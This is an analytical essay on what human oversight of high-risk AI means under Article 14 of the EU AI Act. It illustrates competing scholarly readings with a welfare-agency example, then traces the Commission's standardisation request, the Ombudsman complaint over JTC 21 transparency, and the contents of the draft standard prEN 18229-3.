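A third group of writers judges human oversight more by its results than by what the overseer is allowed to do. They count an arrangement as oversight to the extent that it reduces harm compared with the same system running without it. Ben Green comes closest to this view. According to Laux, Green wants public institutions to justify in writing why they use an algorithm and to support their proposed form of oversight with empirical evidence. For example, an agency that relies on case handlers to oversee suspensions would have to compare the number of wrongful suspensions with and without them.

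The comparison might favour giving people less power. In aviation, some manufacturers let the flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, and others let the pilot override the system. If case handlers cancelled more justified investigations than mistaken ones, a consistent supporter of this reading would have to consider removing their power to override.

Laux sees much merit in Green's approach where a workable benchmark exists, as with deaths and injuries. He is more doubtful about applying it to fundamental rights, because people must first agree on what a good outcome is. An agency can count the suspensions that a tribunal later overturned, but to count cases of unfair treatment it must first settle what fair treatment would have been.

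Sterz and colleagues start from the same aim, reducing risk, but instead of measuring outcomes they work out what a person needs in order to reduce risk reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Without it she could only watch the harm happen. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that she can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.
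- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it. Otherwise she has power but no idea when to use it. The case handler may need to know which records went into a flag, and Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that her mind wanders, or who has hardly slept, may have the button and the knowledge and still fail to act.
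- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A racist overseer of an admissions system could satisfy the other three conditions and use them to do harm. A milder problem is a conflict of roles, such as a case handler who is supposed to catch wrong flags but whose bonus depends on how many investigations she opens.

The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Competence makes a person more likely to meet the conditions, but it is not a separate condition.

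An agency can use the conditions to find out why its oversight fails, but they are harder to use as a test of whether oversight is adequate. An overseer needs "sufficient" power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much that is, because it varies with the context. To judge whether a case handler's knowledge was sufficient, an authority would probably end up counting the incorrect flags she failed to catch.

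### A safeguard for the person affected

Oversight can also be understood from the perspective of the claimant, rather than that of the agency or the overseer as in the earlier readings. It then means that a person subject to a decision can have another human consider her case, hear her objections and correct any mistake. The clearest legal basis for this reading is Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which includes rights to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Laux treats these rights as corrective oversight. He also lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values that scholars such as Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expect human oversight to promote.

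Dignity and the right to contest can require different things. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the Holy See belongs to a group that considers it wrong in itself to let a machine control a human being's life or death, however advanced the machine is. Neither greater accuracy nor a later review answers that objection. Few people would consider suspending a benefit as serious, but a claimant may still feel that nobody should cut off her income without first thinking about her. A right to contest requires less, because a hearing after the decision can satisfy it.

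Under the contest version, a woman whose payment from the agency has stopped could reach an official who has read her file, explain that the system used an old address, and have that official restore her payment. She would be entitled to this even if the system made fewer mistakes than the staff. The weakness of this version is that it depends on claimants coming forward. People who are ill, who do not speak the language or who do not know why the money stopped may never complain, so the mistakes in their cases would go uncorrected.

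### Three hard cases

Three situations at the agency show where the readings part:

1. The clerk: a case handler has the authority to drop flags, but she confirms all eighty she receives each day without reading the files.
2. The stop button: the system suspends payments at night and instructs the bank within seconds. A duty officer can halt it, but never before the night's suspensions have gone out.
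3. The powerless expert: a quality officer checks flagged claims and finds nearly every error, but she can only report them to a manager, who usually upholds the flag.

| Does it count as oversight? | The clerk | The stop button | The powerless expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over each decision | In form only | No | No |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | No, because she does not monitor | Not for that night's suspensions | No, because she cannot intervene |
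| Risk reduction judged by results | No | Only if it prevents later harm | Only if others act on her reports |
| Safeguard for the person affected | No | No | Only if claimants can use her findings |

The clerk's role is constitutive in Laux's sense, since no investigation starts without her. Anyone who values control for the sake of human judgement will still reject her work, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expressly reject the case of a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. If she confirms every flag, the agency makes the same decisions as it would without her, so she reduces no risk. But her approval rate would be the same if she had read the files and found every flag justified, so a high rate alone does not prove that oversight has failed.

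The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues help find the cause of the clerk's behaviour. She may lack knowledge because she handles eighty files a day, or self-control because the job is monotonous. If she does not care about claimants, she lacks fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also warn that overseers who have to file a report whenever they overrule a system may leave an output alone even though they know it is wrong. An agency that asks for written reasons only when a case handler drops a flag may therefore itself have caused the clerk to leave flags in place.

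Sterz and colleagues accept that a worker makes a real decision even when hitting a stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone. The duty officer's stop button is a pseudo-option for that night because pressing it cannot prevent the harm in question. It may still prevent the next night's errors, and the agency can reverse the suspensions in the morning, but that would be too late for someone whose rent was already due. Laux considers even a working stop button a very thin form of oversight if the user of a fully automated system has no other control.

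The readings differ most on the powerless expert. Two of them exclude her because she only observes. But if the software company uses her reports to correct how its system matches addresses, and wrongful suspensions fall by half the next year, anyone who judges by results has to credit the arrangement, although she never overruled a flag. The first year's claimants gain nothing from that improvement unless they can see her findings and take them to someone with the authority to restore their payments.

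Meaningful human control leads to a different kind of answer in all three cases because it depends on the whole system, not on one job. If the software responds to the right reasons and a senior official understands it and accepts responsibility for it, the system can be under meaningful human control even if a clerk is idle and contributes nothing to that control.

### Which readings does Article 14 permit?

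The wording of Article 14 is closest to monitoring with the power to intervene, because the abilities in paragraph 4 include both monitoring and intervening. But nominal power is not enough, because paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. An expert who has neither the power to override an output nor the authority that Article 26 requires could not be an agency's only overseer.

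When Laux wrote in 2023, the AI Act was still under negotiation, and he left open whether Article 14 would cover corrective oversight. The European Parliament had proposed that systems must allow a thorough investigation after an incident. The final Article does not contain that phrase, but it includes the power to "reverse" an output, which can be used only once an output exists. Article 14 therefore covers correction while the system is in use, but probably not an appeal to a tribunal months later.

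Providers and deployers may choose control over each decision, but outside the two-person rule Article 14 does not require it.

The results reading fits the word "effectively", but it is a weak basis for removing human powers. Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system where this would increase the risks or harm its performance, but the legislator left that exception out. A company that sold the agency a system nobody can override could not rely on better error rates alone and would have to argue from the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues take this phrase to mean that a provider need not fully implement every measure in paragraph 4 for every system. The same argument could help the company justify replacing a useless stop button with a fast way of reversing suspensions, though AESIA treats some means of deactivating the system as a requirement.

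Article 14(2) protects the claimant's fundamental rights, so a hearing can be one of the measures that reduce risk. But all five abilities in Article 14(4) belong to the overseer, and Article 14 gives the claimant no right she can invoke herself. She has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or on Article 86 of the AI Act, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

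The clerk's case is the hardest of the three to classify under Article 14. If the article requires only the means of oversight, the software company may have complied fully by giving her a clear screen and a working override, and any fault lies with the agency under Article 26. If "effectively" refers to results, the company is also responsible for whether her oversight works.

The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines that only the Court of Justice can settle such questions authoritatively. Sterz and colleagues expect defining effectiveness to become one of the courts' main tasks under the Act, because a harmonised standard creates only a presumption of conformity. They also see a risk that the standards bodies, which have to write specifications from a vague and uneven list, will produce a standard that fails legal scrutiny.

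## What did the Commission ask the standards bodies to write?

CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on human oversight in response to a formal request that the Commission first adopted in 2023 and replaced in 2025. The 2025 request's section on human oversight is two sentences long. It requires the drafters to cover everything in Article 14, without explaining what the article means.

### The annual work programmes

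A request normally begins as an entry in the annual Union work programme for European standardisation, in which the Commission lists the standards it intends to request. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, obliges it to publish one. The entries on AI are brief:

- **2022.** The main text of *The 2022 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2022) names urgent priorities such as vaccine production, hydrogen and the certification of chips, but not AI. AI comes in the annex, at point 63. The Commission's later draft request describes this point as an intention to request standards "in support of safe and trustworthy Artificial Intelligence systems".
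- **2024.** Action 15 of *The 2024 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2024) announces a revision of the request. It lists thirteen topics for technical specifications, and "human oversight" is the fifth, between transparency and accuracy. The stated aim is that AI systems are safe and trustworthy, respect fundamental values, and "are monitored appropriately throughout their life cycle".
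- **2025.** Action 11 of *The 2025 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2025) refers to the "essential requirements" for high-risk systems without naming human oversight. Its first aim is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence".
- **2026.** CEN and CENELEC report that the programme has 43 actions and five priorities, the first of which is AI and the transition to a data economy. Their summary mentions neither human oversight nor human-centric AI.

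The 2024 entry names human oversight and the 2025 entry calls for human-centric AI, but neither explains its term. An announcement of future work may not need definitions, but a drafter couldn't tell from these entries whether "human-centric" requires a person to decide each benefit claim.

Two other documents have almost the same name. CEN and CENELEC publish a yearly work programme, and the 2026 edition sets out their priorities for the year, including AI (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). When the Commission sends them a request, they must also submit a work programme for that request, with the planned standards and a timetable. Only the work programme for the request has to contain a detailed plan for the standard on human oversight.

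### From the 2022 draft to the 2025 request

The European Commission's services circulated the *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* on 5 December 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. It set a deadline of 31 January 2025 for standards in ten areas. Its section on human oversight called for measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the user (now called the "deployer" in the Act) carries out. The measures had to enable users to "understand, monitor, interpret, assess and intervene in" relevant aspects of the system's operation. Where justified, the standards bodies also had to define oversight measures for particular kinds of AI system.

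On 22 May 2023, the Commission adopted its first request, C(2023)3215, for European standards in the areas covered by the proposed AI Act. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, but in September 2024, soon after the Act entered into force, they reported significant delays. The Commission responded with a new request, C(2025)3871 of 23 June 2025, which asks for harmonised standards.

The Commission explains in the recitals of its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) that the scope and the list of deliverables should stay as they were in 2023. However, the detailed requirements in Annex II had to follow the final text of the Act. Section 2.5 of that annex, on human oversight, requires specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14" and contains nothing else of substance. The table compares this section with the 2022 draft.

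| Subject | Draft of December 2022 | Request of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures built in by the provider | Requested expressly | Only through Article 14(3) |
| Measures for the deployer to carry out | Requested expressly | Only through Article 14(3) |
| What people must be able to do | Understand, monitor, interpret, assess and intervene | The five abilities in Article 14(4) |
| Automation bias | Not mentioned | Only through Article 14(4)(b) |
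| Two-person check for remote biometric identification | Requested expressly | Only through Article 14(5) |
| Measures for particular kinds of system | Requested where justified | Promised in Section 1 but missing from Section 2.5 |

The newer wording refers to the whole of Article 14, so the drafters cannot leave out automation bias, which the Commission's services did not mention in 2022. But it adds no detail to the Act, whereas other sections of the same annex do. In the section on accuracy, the Commission explains what it means by accuracy, warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy, and requires providers to select, declare and measure accuracy levels. The section on oversight has nothing comparable, so the software company in the welfare example can expect a standard with rules for measuring how often its flags are right, but perhaps not how often a case handler catches the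 wrong ones.

### The missing vertical specifications

Most of the requested standards are horizontal, which means they apply to high-risk systems of every kind. A vertical specification applies to one sector or type of use. For example, one for benefit systems could require the screen to show the date of each record that led to a flag, because old addresses are a common source of error.

Section 1 of Annex II says that Sections 2.5 and 2.6 lay down "specific requirements for vertical specifications" on human oversight and accuracy. Section 2.5, on human oversight, contains no such requirement, although Section 2.6, on accuracy, asks for tools and metrics specific to certain AI systems, where justified.

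The most likely explanation is an editing mistake. Nearly the same sentence appears in the 2022 draft, where it was correct because Section 2.5 still asked for system-specific measures. The 2025 decision also has other signs of hasty editing, such as the word "new" in square brackets in Article 1. One could also argue that the Commission still wants vertical specifications on oversight but failed to say which ones. Either way, the drafters have no instruction they can follow.

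The standards bodies may still write vertical specifications, which Section 1 permits in general, in view of a system's intended purpose or context of use. Where the standards do not consider each purpose, Section 1 requires them to offer at least a range of technical solutions that the manufacturer can assess and apply to its own system. For the welfare agency, this means that the standard may describe several ways of showing a case handler why the system flagged a claim, without specifying which is suitable for benefit claims, and let the software company choose. This saves the drafters a great deal of work, since Annex III covers eight very different areas, but it leaves part of the decision to the provider.

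### What the drafters have to decide

The general requirements in Annex II narrow the drafters' choices somewhat. The drafters must take full account of the Act's recitals, including recital 73 on human oversight, gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and consider the costs for small companies. They may define terms that the Act leaves undefined, such as human oversight, but not in a way that contradicts the legislator's intentions. If a standard covers only part of a legal requirement, they must state this in the standard's own annex.

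Two of the requirements matter especially for oversight. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. A drafter who wants a test of whether case handlers catch wrong flags may therefore find that no such test is established enough to count as good practice.

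Within these limits, the drafters have to settle what Article 14 leaves open, such as whether the software company has to test its system with real overseers and, if so, how many wrong flags those overseers have to catch.

The new request gave the drafters little time to decide any of this. Article 1 set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for the standards, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the decision. The updated work programme was due two months after notification, about a week before the standards were due. The deadline passed without a finished standard on oversight. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

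### How the Commission will judge the result

In a reply to the European Ombudsman dated 12 February 2026, the European Commission said its staff will assess the standards using a checklist originally written for outside consultants. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company or other operator.

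These criteria are sensible for lifts and toys, but they are difficult to apply to human oversight because a strict reviewer could object to both vague and precise requirements. If the drafters write that overseers must be able to oversee the system effectively, they repeat the law and leave plenty of room for arbitrary choices. If they write that overseers must catch at least 80 per cent of wrong flags in a test, the requirement is clear and reproducible, but they have interpreted the law by deciding that "effectively" refers to results.

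Good oversight depends heavily on the case handler's training and workload. Because these are the agency's responsibility, a standard that met the criterion about competence and resources could hardly regulate them. However, the Commission does not seem to apply the criterion rigidly. Arthur Cox reports that it has cited EN 18286, a standard about how providers organise their own compliance.

In its policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, also asks for standards that address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than risks to an organisation's own goals. The JRC says the standards should focus on AI systems as products, cover their whole life cycle, and contain requirements that are prescriptive and clear enough to check. Under that advice, a clause telling the software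 company merely to "consider" suitable oversight measures would be too weak, because almost any company could claim to have complied.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the JRC and the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, reviewed all the existing drafts against the checklist. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each covered. The Commission describes these as general findings and does not single out the draft on oversight.

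A year later, the Commission had no plan to write common specifications in place of the late standards, though it was considering guidance to fill the gap. It would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards inadequate. CEN and CENELEC therefore make the first attempt to define oversight in technical terms, and the Commission can reject the result.

### Who should settle value questions?

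A required catch rate of 80 per cent allows one in five of a welfare agency's wrong flags to lead to an investigation, and perhaps to a family losing its income for a time. Engineers can measure the rate, but their expertise doesn't tell them which rate is acceptable.

*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) considers who should make such choices. It describes three ways standards bodies could deal with abstract values such as fairness, transparency and accountability.

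In the first, the standards bodies answer the hard questions themselves. For the welfare agency, the committee would choose the 80 per cent. Providers would know exactly what to do, but the choice would lack democratic legitimacy, because the technical discussions behind standards tend to exclude the public and non-specialists.

The second route is to write down existing consensus. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt examined the history of a major standards body and found that it had usually done this. The standard would require that an overseer be able to override a flag, since most people agree on that, but would omit how many wrong flags she may miss, since they don't agree on the figure. The software company or the agency would then have to decide, while the reference to a European standard would give claimants a false sense of safety.

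Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt recommend the third approach, which they call "ethical disclosure by default". The standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. People with the legitimacy to make the value choice would make it locally, using the published information. For example, the software company might have to test its system with case handlers under realistic workloads and publish how many wrong flags the handlers missed. The agency's political leadership could then decide, after hearing claimants' organisations, whether the figure was acceptable.

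This proposal fits the request well in some respects, since the drafters would specify a reproducible test without having to choose a pass mark. But deciding what to test is itself a value choice. For example, a company that reports the average number of missed flags may conceal that case handlers miss far more of them for migrants. An agency under pressure to save money is also not a neutral judge of how many wrongful suspensions it can accept.

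The presumption of conformity creates a more serious legal difficulty. If a provider could comply just by testing its system and publishing the results, a system whose overseers caught almost nothing would be presumed to meet Article 14 as long as the company reported this honestly. Yet Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. A standard based on disclosure would therefore need a minimum level of performance. Someone would have to choose that level, so disclosure would reduce the number of value choices the committee makes but not remove them all.

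### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

If the committee has to make some value choices, it matters who sits on it and whether outsiders can follow its work. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors business lobbying in the EU, alleges that technology companies dominate the standards bodies and push for weak rules, while independent experts and civil society are outnumbered and underfunded. It also argues that defining bias or fairness "is not simply a technical matter". The report draws on public documents, social media analysis and interviews with more than ten people active in AI standardisation.

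In answers it had given the group shortly before publication, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle for standards organisations and pointed to the code of conduct that they bring to participants' attention at each meeting. This did not satisfy the group, and in July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to:

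- publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the AI standards;
- have consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- make the committee's minutes and working documents public;
- improve the balance between business and other interests.

The group relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group concluded that the process for writing these standards must also be open.

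The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, Anjinho (2025) put detailed questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents.

### The replies of the Commission and the standards bodies

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts. Seven of its officials follow the work of JTC 21. But it described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and said it has no power to interfere with the technical substance as long as the procedure is lawful and the content matches the Act. This position is hard to reconcile with the oversight standard, whose technical substance includes decisions about what people are owed.

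On transparency, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the *Official Journal* cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it did not know who employed the experts, because the online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each one.

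CEN and CENELEC answered separately, in an annex to the Commission's reply. Under their internal rules, working documents should not go outside the bodies cooperating on them. They pointed to the public enquiry and said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The public enquiry is the most useful of these for a claimants' organisation, but it comes after the committee has agreed on a draft and made most of its choices.

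The two sides also disagree about balance. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is evidence against the claim that industry outnumbers everyone else, but it is weaker than it looks. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the independents might include consultants who work for technology companies, a connection the complainant wants them to declare. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to write the text.

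Some outside groups do take part. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that about 200 participants from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Consumer, trade union and small-business organisations attended, as did Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. The EU pays several such organisations for their standards work. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all subjects, not only AI. The Commission concedes that these organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

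The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude every provider of AI systems, along with their staff's technical knowledge. That is a good reason to let providers take part, but a weak reason to keep their names secret. JTC 21 could let a provider's employee help write the oversight standard and still publish her employer's name.

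Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to include different groups, but important questions about transparency remained open. The Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness. As of 19 October 2026, the case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), listed no preliminary assessment or outcome.

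Part of the dispute may move to the legislator. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming the standardisation rules. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the reform would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to involve civil society, academia and public authorities, add transparency requirements, and guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law. It is also meant to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so it will probably come too late to affect JTC 21's first standard on human oversight.

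## What does the draft European standard on human oversight contain?

JTC 21 responded to the Commission's two sentences with a draft of about thirty pages, prEN 18229-3. National standards bodies released it for public comment in the summer of 2026. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 30 July, and the German one, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August. Germany took comments until 7 October. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but the requirements are in the paid text and may still change.

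The national bodies' votes on the oversight draft do not appear to be public yet. These bodies had twelve weeks to vote on the earlier draft of EN 18286, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. If the same period applied to the oversight draft, voting would have closed in late October 2026.

### How oversight got a standard of its own

JTC 21 first planned a single framework standard for trustworthy AI. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* presents it as an entry point to more detailed standards on subjects such as accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The committee later divided the framework into parts, and Part 1 covered human oversight, transparency and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does).

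In December 2025 ETUC expected Part 1 to go to public enquiry on 23 January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group discussed the last objections on 7 and 9 January and sent the text to the Commission. The Commission had announced that, before every requested standard went to enquiry, it would check whether the text could become a harmonised standard.

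In March, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, listed a new Part 3 on "transparency and human oversight". Part 1 reached its enquiry only on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and by then it covered only logging. When the draft of Part 3 came out in July, it no longer covered transparency. The enquiry on oversight therefore began six months later than planned. It is unclear whether the Commission's check caused the split.

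The move has left some references out of date. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, still cites Part 1 as the text on human oversight, and so does the guide that AESIA revised in December 2025. Both references now lead to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which explains what events to log and how long to keep the logs.

### The accelerated procedure

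CEN and CENELEC had already decided in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a package of exceptional, temporary measures meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the formal vote could be skipped. ETUC reports that two weeks earlier the technical board had also postponed new AI projects with no direct link to the Commission's request.

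Skipping the formal vote after the national bodies approve a draft makes the enquiry less useful to people who comment, because JTC 21 then deals with their comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a claimants' organisation objects that the oversight draft lets an agency give case handlers too little time per file. The committee could agree and still publish the text unchanged. The Commission could then cite that version, and providers could rely on it for the presumption of conformity while the committee worked on the next one.

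A draft can also fail, as the quality management standard EN 18286 did in January 2026. Too few national members voted for it, whether counted by number or by population, and ETUC reports that it drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July. It is the only AI standard that has legal effect, and it took effect without the shortcut, just under a year after its enquiry began. At the same pace, the oversight standard would take legal effect in mid-July 2027, about four and a half months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. A positive vote could bring that date forward.

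A faster procedure gives outsiders fewer chances to object, so it matters more that they can follow the work. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more openly. The comment period in Germany had ended seven weeks earlier.

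### How the draft lines up with Article 14

The core of the draft is clause 5, which fills about thirteen pages. It calls the overseer the "designated person". The official list of correspondences with the Act is in Annex ZA. Matched by subject, the headings line up with the Act like this:

| Article 14 | Headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|
| (3) Measures by provider and deployer | 5.3 Measure categories; 5.4 Deployer-implemented measures |
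| (4)(a) Understand and monitor the system | 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring; 5.6.2 Training material; 6.1 Instructions for use |
| (4)(b) Remain aware of automation bias | 5.5.1 Awareness; 5.5.2 Testing |
| (4)(c) Interpret the output correctly | 5.6.1 Output interpretation support |
| (4)(d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | 5.7.2 Disregard; 5.7.3 Override; 5.7.4 Reverse |
| (4)(e) Stop the system in a safe state | 5.7.5 Safe state transition |
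| (5) Two-person check for remote biometric identification | 5.8 RBI systems |

The draft follows the Act closely and, like Article 14(4), is organised around what the overseer can do. The power in item (d) to decide not to use the system has no heading of its own, though another clause may cover it. No heading mentions appeals, the people affected by the system's decisions, or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

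The separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing are useful because the three words are easily confused and the Act doesn't define them. In ordinary usage, a case handler disregards a flag if she decides the claim as though the flag did not exist. She overrides the system if she replaces its answer with her own, for instance by entering "pay" where it had entered "suspend". She reverses a suspension if she undoes it after it has taken effect. Only the first two can spare the claimant any loss, because a reversal restores the money but doesn't refund the late fee on the rent.

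Article 14 leaves open whether the agency's system is in a safe state if it stops while payments are still on hold. The draft standard's clause on safe states may settle this.

### Deployers, automation bias and biometric identification

Clause 5.4 deals with measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. Its headings cover the conditions for doing so, "limitations on residual risk" (the risk that remains after other measures) and notifications. If the second heading introduces a cap on the risk that a provider may hand over, it would help to settle whether Article 14(3) lets the provider choose instructions over software. The provider could then no longer address a serious risk with instructions alone. The full text would be needed to determine where the cap lies.

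Measures left to the deployer are also the most likely to be documented but not carried out. The law firm DLA Piper makes this point in discussing a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. A governance document may keep a person "in the loop" when in practice that person has little time or information. The checklist includes logs, performance indicators, escalation procedures, appeal mechanisms and an analysis of causes after a failure, and an agency could use it now, without waiting for the standard.

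The draft seems to go further than the Act on automation bias. The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of it, while the draft has one heading on awareness and another on testing. Both sub-clauses and the clause after them start on page 21, so the part on testing can hardly be a detailed protocol. The heading also doesn't specify whether the people tested are volunteers in the provider's laboratory or the agency's own staff working on their usual caseload.

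Remote biometric identification has its own clause, with five sub-clauses over about two pages. One sub-clause concerns the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests that the software should block an identification until people have reviewed it. That sub-clause is the clearest case of constitutive oversight in the table of contents, and it follows from the two-person rule in Article 14(5).

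Another sub-clause concerns the reviewers' independence. A second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may repeat it. Recital 73 allows both to work for the same organisation, so independence could mean anything from separate screens to separate employers. A further sub-clause sets competency requirements for the reviewers. This departs from the preference in the Commission's checklist for requirements on the product rather than on the people using it. But Article 14(5) requires competent reviewers, so the drafters could hardly leave competency out.

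### The international documents

ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, are also preparing a document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. According to the description that ETUC passes on, it gives guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems, and uses "human oversight" to mean both. This definition includes control, whereas the Act leaves the relation between control and oversight open. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105 Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the enquiry in Germany, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42105 Information technology* (2025) lists a draft for comment dated 24 November 2025. Neither catalogue entry records a final version.

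ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, which consists of recommendations, so a company could follow it in full and still have no presumption of conformity. But the company could use the document to explain its choices to an authority.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, is about the controllability of automated AI systems. It treats control as an engineering property and covers whether someone outside the system can observe its state, change that state and take over. This is useful for testing an override button, but a system can be fully controllable in this sense even if nobody at the agency has the time or authority to control it.

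### Three categories of oversight measure

Clause 5.3 sorts oversight measures into three categories. The names have a plain meaning, which the welfare agency can illustrate:

- Retrospective review: staff examine outputs afterwards, for example a sample of last week's suspensions.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the system or a monitoring tool raises an alert, and a case handler looks at that claim.
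- Continuous monitoring: someone watches the system while it runs and steps in if, say, suspensions suddenly double.

None of the three categories is named for a person approving each decision before it takes effect, though the draft may well allow prior approval within one of them. In Laux's terms, retrospective review is corrective, and so is continuous monitoring when the system acts without waiting for a person. An alert can lead to either kind of oversight, depending on whether the system holds the payment decision until the case handler has looked at it. The category names therefore suggest that, outside biometric identification, people supervise and correct.

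Staffing is an obvious reason. Suppose a national welfare agency's system produces 20,000 outputs a day, each of them either "pay" or "suspend", and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The number of reviewers is

*reviewers = outputs per day × share reviewed × minutes per output ÷ minutes in a shift*

Reviewing all 20,000 outputs at two minutes each takes 40,000 minutes. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, so the agency needs about 83 reviewers. A 2% sample is 400 outputs, which take 800 minutes and need fewer than two reviewers. These figures leave out breaks, meetings and sick leave. If reviewers spend six hours of each shift reading files, the agency needs about 111 reviewers for the full review and just over two for the sample.

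The arrangements protect claimants from different things. The table assumes that alerts go off for 5% of outputs.

| Arrangement | Staff needed | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | About 83 a day | Any mistake that a reviewer can recognise in two minutes | Mistakes that only show in the full file |
| Alert-triggered intervention | About 4 a day | Mistakes in claims that raise an alert, if the system waits | Mistakes that look normal to the system |
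| Continuous monitoring | 1 per shift | Further harm after a sudden change in the figures | Single wrong suspensions |
| Retrospective review of a 2% sample | Under 2 a day | Repetition of an error that turns up in the sample | The first harm, and most individual errors |

Keeping one monitor on duty day and night takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, which is more than four full-time employees can work.

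If 1% of the outputs are wrong, there are 200 wrong outputs a day, and a random 2% sample contains about four of them. The chance that it contains none is only about 2%, so the agency will almost certainly learn on the first day that something is wrong. But the other 196 or so mistakes remain uncorrected unless somebody looks for them. Rare errors take longer to detect. Suppose the system mishandles 20 claims a day from people with two surnames. The sample has about a 67% chance of missing all of them on any one day, and about a 13% chance over five days. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong output she sees, which is optimistic.

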